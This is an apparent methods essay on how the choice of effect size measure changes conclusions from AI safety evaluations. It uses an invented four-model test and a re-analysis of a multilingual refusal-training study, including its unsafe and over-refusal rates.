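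A random-effects model can produce an estimate for each AI model as well as an average. Each separate estimate is the model's own result moved towards the average, and it moves further when the result is less precise or τ is smaller. Here τ is 17 points, so Model A's risk difference would only go from 40 points to 37, and the separate results can be used almost unchanged.

For a developer with access to the new model, testing it is usually better than relying on a forecast. If the model behaved like Model A, a hundred trials in each condition would estimate its risk difference to within about 13 points, while the prediction interval from the four invented models extends 61 points either way. Pooled forecasts are more useful when direct testing isn't possible, such as when the model doesn't exist yet or a regulator is writing a rule for models it will never test.

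## When the choice of measure changes the conclusion

Researchers use tests on a few models to decide whether an intervention works, how large its effect is, which model gains most, and why models differ. Switching to a different effect size measure seldom reverses the conclusion about whether the intervention works, but it changes the other conclusions much more easily, especially the explanation of why models differ.

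### Four conclusions from the same counts

The table shows the results for the four invented models. Each average covers only the models for which the measure is defined, and the averages of the two percentages come from the log response ratios.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Average | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | 65% to 25% | 11% to 4% | 90% to 70% | 0% to 0% | | |
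| PND | 100% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 55% | A |
| NAP | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.825 | A |
| Within-case SMD | 3.58 | 1.07 | 2.83 | undefined | 2.49 | A |
| Risk difference, in points | 40 | 7 | 20 | 0 | 16.75 | A |
| Fall in unsafe rate | 62% | 64% | 22% | undefined | 52% | B |
| Rise in safe rate | 114% | 8% | 200% | 0% | 62% | C |
| Log odds ratio | −1.72 | −1.09 | −1.35 | undefined | −1.38 | A |

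In every row, Models A, B and C improved and Model D didn't get worse. For a single model, the risk difference, the response ratios and the odds ratio always show the same direction of change, because each shows an improvement exactly when the unsafe rate has fallen.

Averaging different effect measures over the same models can even lead to opposite conclusions about whether an intervention helped. Suppose an instruction lowers one model's unsafe rate from 50% to 40% and raises another's from 1% to 3%. The average risk difference is a fall of 4 percentage points, but the average log response ratio is 0.44, which means a 55% increase in unsafe behaviour. A company that uses both models equally would have fewer unsafe responses overall. Neither average shows that the instruction tripled the rate in the safer model, and the company should still find out why it did.

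The size of the effect is harder to compare across rows. A drop of 17 points, a halving of unsafe responses and a shift of 2.5 standard deviations all correctly describe the result of the invented test. They can seem to conflict when someone translates them into words such as "small" or "large".

Model A gains most on five of the seven measures, but the measures aren't all independent. PND, NAP and the within-case SMD all compare the change with the variation between batches, so they tend to favour the same models. Model B comes first on the share of its misbehaviour that the instruction removed, and Model C comes first on how much more often it behaves safely than before.

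Explanations of why the effect varies between models are the conclusions most sensitive to the choice of measure. Suppose a researcher suspects that the effect depends on how badly a model behaved to begin with. The models, from lowest to highest baseline unsafe rate, are D, B, A and C. The instruction seems to work best on the worst-behaved models if the measure is the relative rise in the safe rate (0%, 8%, 114%, 200%), but worst on them if it is the relative fall in the unsafe rate (64%, 62%, 22%, leaving out Model D). The risk difference rises and then falls across the same order.

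All of these formulas contain the baseline rate, so the effect will almost inevitably be related to the baseline. With so few models, a relationship could also easily appear by chance, since three effects in random order will steadily rise or fall one time in three. An explanation of the variation should at least hold on two scales before anyone relies on it.

### Verbal labels

Published benchmarks give effect sizes verbal labels, such as "large". In *A discussion of alternatives for establishing empirical benchmarks*, Manolov, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) collected the main ones for single-case research. The next table applies these and Cohen's benchmarks to the averages from the invented test.

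| Source of the benchmark | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| PND's developers | PND 55% | Small or questionable |
| NAP's developers, judging graphs by eye | NAP 0.825 | Medium |
| A later team, also judging graphs by eye | NAP 0.825 | Less than small |
| Ranking among earlier single-case results | NAP 0.825 | Just below the middle |
| Cohen, applied to the within-case SMD | 2.49 | Large |
| Cohen, applied to the between-case SMD | 0.38 | Between small and medium |

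An author could therefore describe the effect in the same 800 trials as questionable or large and cite a published source for either label. Model B's result alone counts as ineffective by its PND of 40%, medium by its NAP of 0.82 and large by its corrected SMD of 0.86.

The two sets of NAP labels differ because they come from different judgements. NAP's developers looked at 200 data sets and proposed what they called "very tentative" ranges: up to 0.65 is small, 0.66 to 0.92 medium, and 0.93 or more large. Petersen-Brown, Karich and Symons later had observers judge each graph by set criteria, then looked for the NAP values that best matched those judgements, which were 0.93 for a small effect and 0.96 for a large one. Even on the team's own data, these cut-offs missed about a quarter of the effects the observers had seen.

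Manolov and colleagues sorted the NAP values of 38 participants from a review of assistive technology by how the original researchers had described each effect. The median was 0.81 for effects described as small, 0.97 for moderate ones and 0.91 for large ones. Manolov and colleagues present these figures as preliminary, but the lower median for large effects than for moderate ones gives little reason to think that NAP values match what practitioners mean by a large effect.

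Benchmarks also transfer poorly between fields, because a result that is ordinary in one field could be impressive in a different one. Another team calculated quartiles of Tau-U for 131 school psychology studies and got values about 0.2 lower than those from an earlier sample that mixed school psychology with special education and behavioural psychology.

Testing AI models adds a further obstacle because the analyst chooses the batch size. By the developers' ranges, Model A's expected NAP is medium in batches of 5 and large in batches of 20, although the model behaves identically in both. Ranking a result among earlier safety tests would have the same problem unless they all used the same batch size and similar models. The ranking would also show only whether the result is better than usual, and a better-than-usual result may still be poor if the usual intervention is poor.

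Manolov and colleagues still defend labels as an aid to readers, and say that practical criteria, where they exist, are arguably the best kind. Their example is a study of people with dementia who received recorded prompts while washing their hands. Its NAP was 0.91. The original researchers had also defined levels of dependence by how many times a caregiver intervened per trial: more than 10 was constant cuing, 5 to 10 was minimal and fewer than 5 was occasional. With the prompts, caregivers intervened 5.3 times on average, which is in the minimal range. That is a good result but leaves room for improvement.

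The counterpart in a safety test is a limit on the unsafe rate. If a developer sets the limit at 5%, Models B and D meet it with the instruction, and Models A and C don't. Such a limit seems far more useful than any of the labels, though the developer has to justify choosing 5%.

### When a model drops out

Three of the measures in the first table are undefined for Model D, the safest of the four models. An analyst who lists all the averages side by side is therefore comparing averages over four models with averages over only the other three.

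Leaving Model D out of every row would make the averages comparable, but it would also make the instruction look better. The average risk difference would rise from 16.75 to 22.3 points. Average PND would rise from 55% to 73%, which would change its label from "small or questionable" to "effective". Average NAP would rise from 0.825 to 0.93, which would change its label from "medium" to "large".

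A single response can decide whether a model is included in an average. Suppose Model D had given one unsafe response in its 100 baseline trials and none with the instruction. Its within-case SMD would be 0.45, and the average SMD would fall from 2.49 to 1.98. Its response ratio would still need a correction for the zero, and adding half a response to each count gives a reduction of 67%, which would raise the average reduction from 52% to 56%. So one extra unsafe response out of 800 would make the instruction look less effective by the SMD and more effective by the response ratio. The average risk difference would only rise from 16.75 to 17 points.

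An analyst interested only in models that misbehave should exclude Model D from every measure and state that reason. If Model D is excluded only from the measures whose formulas can't include it, the analyst is answering different questions in different rows.

### Comparisons in single-case research

In *Single-case synthesis tools II*, Zimmerman, Pustejovsky and colleagues (2018) checked how much these choices matter on real data. They applied six measures to studies of sensory-based interventions, a common type of treatment for young children. Three were nonoverlap indices (PND, the improvement rate difference and Tau). The others were the within-case SMD and the two versions of the log response ratio.

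Five of the six measures led to the same overall conclusion, that the interventions were unlikely to improve behaviour. The improvement rate difference was the exception, as one would expect, because in Pustejovsky's simulations its average was above zero even when a treatment did nothing. A reader who treats zero as "no effect" on this measure can therefore mistake an ineffective treatment for an effective one. The disagreement looks more like a known flaw in one measure than real uncertainty about whether the interventions work.

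The agreement didn't extend to subgroups, where Zimmerman and colleagues' conclusions varied with the measure. In the invented test, too, the direction of the effect stayed the same across measures while the explanations changed.

Odom, Barton and colleagues (2018), in *Between-case standardized effect size analysis of single case designs*, tested two between-case methods on two existing reviews, one of interventions to encourage children to play with objects and the other of sensory interventions. The effects were larger for object play than for the sensory interventions, consistent with the original reviews' conclusions.

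This is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding, since almost any sensible measure should separate a fairly successful type of treatment from a fairly unsuccessful one. Odom and colleagues also still had concerns about using the methods across different single-case designs. The two comparisons are not fully independent either, because Barton and Pustejovsky worked on both and both cover sensory interventions.

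### A published AI study under several measures

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained language models to refuse harmful requests in many languages. They made the training data by replacing the harmful words in English prompts with placeholders, translating the templates, and filling the gaps with harmful or harmless terms. They fine-tuned open models to refuse the harmful versions and answer the harmless ones, then trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers, most of them generated by the models themselves.

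They tested with translations of 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts that they had kept out of the training data. Another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe. The next table gives the average unsafe rate across non-English languages before and after both stages of training, with effect sizes calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Unsafe rate | Risk difference | Reduction | Log odds ratio | PND | NAP | SMD |
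|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% to 2.9% | 18.6 points | 87% | −2.22 | 86% | 0.99 | 2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% to 2.0% | 13.9 points | 87% | −2.23 | 98% | 1.00 | 2.07 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% to 1.4% | 8.9 points | 86% | −2.09 | 97% | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% to 1.3% | 1.0 point | 43% | −0.58 | – | – | – |

The last three columns treat each of 59 languages as a batch, which is possible only for the three models with published rates per language. Unlike random batches, languages aren't interchangeable, so the standard deviation used to calculate the SMD includes real differences between languages as well as chance variation.

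The choice of measure doesn't change the main conclusion, because all four models became safer on every measure available for them. In the three models with rates per language, the unsafe rate fell in 176 of 177 comparisons. The exception was Olmo in Amharic, where it rose from 5.8% to 23.1%.

Which model gained most depends on the measure. Olmo has by far the largest risk difference but the lowest PND. Its lowest baseline rate was 4.1%, in Welsh, and eight languages were still above that after training, although seven of the eight had improved. PND compares each language's rate after training with the Welsh baseline instead of the language's own, so Olmo scores low because it was already fairly safe in one language.

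On the other measures, the three models with PND values are nearly equal. The small differences in their percentage reductions mean little, because the published intervals for Apertus-8B alone are consistent with a reduction of about 80% to 91%, if the rates before and after training are treated as independent. On a second set of harmful prompts, derived from the WildGuardMix data, Apertus-8B had the largest percentage reduction of the three and Llama the smallest, the reverse of their order on HarmBench.

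The choice of measure also changes what needs explaining. In percentage points, the effect varies widely, and a model's baseline rate predicts it perfectly, since models with higher baselines improved more. In percentages, the training removed about the same share of unsafe answers from each of the first three models, so there is no difference among them to explain. Only Apertus-v1.5-8B differs. Its rate started at 2.3% and had risen to 3.0% after fine-tuning but before the second stage of training, an increase of 0.7 points, or 30%.

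The choice of what to measure would have affected the conclusions much more than the choice of effect size did. If Neuwinger and colleagues had tested only in English, Olmo's unsafe rate would have gone from 1.3% to 0.3%. That 1-point improvement would have been the smallest of the first three models instead of the largest.

The choice of judge can also change which model appears to improve more. In a check on 5,000 answers from Apertus-8B and Llama, the reductions on the HarmBench prompts were 8.4 points for Apertus and 13.7 for Llama with the main judge, 13.1 and 10.7 with Llama Guard 4, and 6.5 and 17.0 with a third judge. Both models improved under all three judges.

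The largest reversal appears in how often the models refused harmless versions of the same prompts, which Neuwinger and colleagues also measured. Outside English, Olmo's refusals rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, a 17.1-point increase that nearly matches its 18.6-point gain in safety. Apertus-v1.5-8B, which gained least in safety, improved most here, with refusals falling from 23.2% to 6.0%. Some of these refusals may be justified, because human raters agreed that the "harmless" prompts were harmless only 65% of the time. None of the effect sizes in this report would show that Olmo had become much less helpful if they were computed only for the unsafe rate.

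### Choosing a measure

The first step is to state the question, because most of the disagreements above come from measures that answer different ones.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many unsafe responses will the intervention prevent? | Risk difference |
| What share of existing misbehaviour does it remove? | Log response ratio of the unsafe rate, reported as a percentage |
| What rate should we expect in a model with a different baseline? | Log odds ratio |
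| Did ratings on an ordered scale improve? | NAP on individual trials |
| Is the model now safe enough? | The unsafe rate itself, against a stated limit |
| How does the result compare with experiments on separate groups? | Between-case SMD |

The next step is to exclude measures that the data can't support. Response ratios need a scale with a true zero and some unsafe responses at baseline. A within-case SMD needs batches that vary, and a between-case SMD needs at least three models. A small pilot of the baseline condition will usually show which models are near the floor, so the researcher can choose a measure before seeing any effect of the intervention.

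The researcher should choose one primary measure before collecting the main data. Manolov, Moeyaert and Fingerhut, in *A Priori Justification for Effect Measures in Single-Case Experimental Designs*, argue for this because the field has many measures and no agreement on which is best. Reviewers often recommend reporting several so that readers can check whether the results agree. But calculating several also makes it more likely that at least one will favour the intervention, and a researcher may then report only that one.

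They propose a flowchart for choosing a measure based on facts known in advance, such as the design, whether the study has several participants, and whether the researcher expects a trend. They try it on a published plan for a study of three participants, repeated with three more. The researchers who wrote the plan expected trends and wanted to know how consistent the effects were, so the flowchart leads to a multilevel model that includes both. If the data do not fit the chosen model, the researcher may change it but should say that the data prompted the change.

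Model B's results show how easily a researcher could choose an analysis for the result it gives. The 95% intervals for its risk difference, response ratios, odds ratio and corrected SMD all include the value for no effect, as does the recommended interval for its NAP. But the cruder NAP interval, two standard errors either side of the estimate, starts at 0.56 and excludes the no-effect value of 0.50. A researcher who wanted a positive result could report only that interval, and readers would see nothing wrong with the published number.

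Researchers have the same freedom when they average results. One small test has 20 possible averages, depending on which of the seven measures in the first table is used, whether Model D is included (where there is a choice), and whether the weights are simple or precision-based (where a standard error exists). The plan should therefore also specify the weights, the treatment of zeros, the batch size and the grader.

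The researcher should report the raw counts for each model, whatever the primary measure is. Readers can calculate every rate-based measure from four numbers per model, and the other measures from the counts per batch. This takes little space, since the complete data for the invented test fit in a table of four rows.

The researcher can use the remaining measures as a sensitivity check, but the check is informative only if the researcher says which conclusion is being tested. If another measure ranks the models differently, that undermines a claim that one model responds best, but not a claim that the intervention works. If the average changes direction, the researcher should look at each model separately before claiming anything about the average.

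Some advice from single-case researchers conflicts with this procedure. *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* recommends calculating the candidate measures, ruling out any that conflict with visual inspection of the graphs, and publishing the rejected results as supplementary material. If several measures remain and the analyst wants only one, it suggests the one that agrees best with the graphs. If none stands out, it prefers the log response ratio, then NAP, then the within-case SMD.

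A graph can show a trend, an unusual session, or a nearly constant baseline that has made the SMD implausibly large. For people measured over weeks, a graph often contains information that no single index captures.

Still, choosing the measure that agrees with the graph means choosing it after seeing the results, and visual inspection isn't a firm standard. The review of benchmarks by Manolov and colleagues cites several studies in which trained analysts disagreed about the same graphs. The choice of axis also changes how the results look. On an ordinary axis, Model A's drop from 13 unsafe responses per batch to 5 looks much bigger than Model B's drop from 2.2 to 0.8. On a logarithmic axis, the two drops look about the same. So either the risk difference or the response ratio can agree with the graph, depending on the axis.

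The graph is also less useful in most safety tests. If every trial is a fresh conversation and the order is random, the data should show no trend or gradual onset. A graph is still worth making because it can reveal a faulty batch or a change in the test setup. The researcher should use it to check the data and explain odd results, but keep the primary measure as planned.

The guide's order of preference also needs adjusting. It leaves out measures that depend on the original units because it was written for reviews in which one study counts outbursts and another times them. Safety tests of the same behaviour usually share a unit, the unsafe rate, so the risk difference can be used. It seems the best default for a developer's decisions, reported alongside the percentage reduction for models that misbehave often enough for one to be calculated.

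For the invented test, a researcher following this procedure might write that the instruction reduced the unsafe rate by 40 points in Model A, 20 in Model C and 7 in Model B, though the Model B result is uncertain, and that Model D gave no unsafe responses in either condition. The researcher would add from the sensitivity check that no measure showed harm in any model, but that the model that gained most depended on the measure used.
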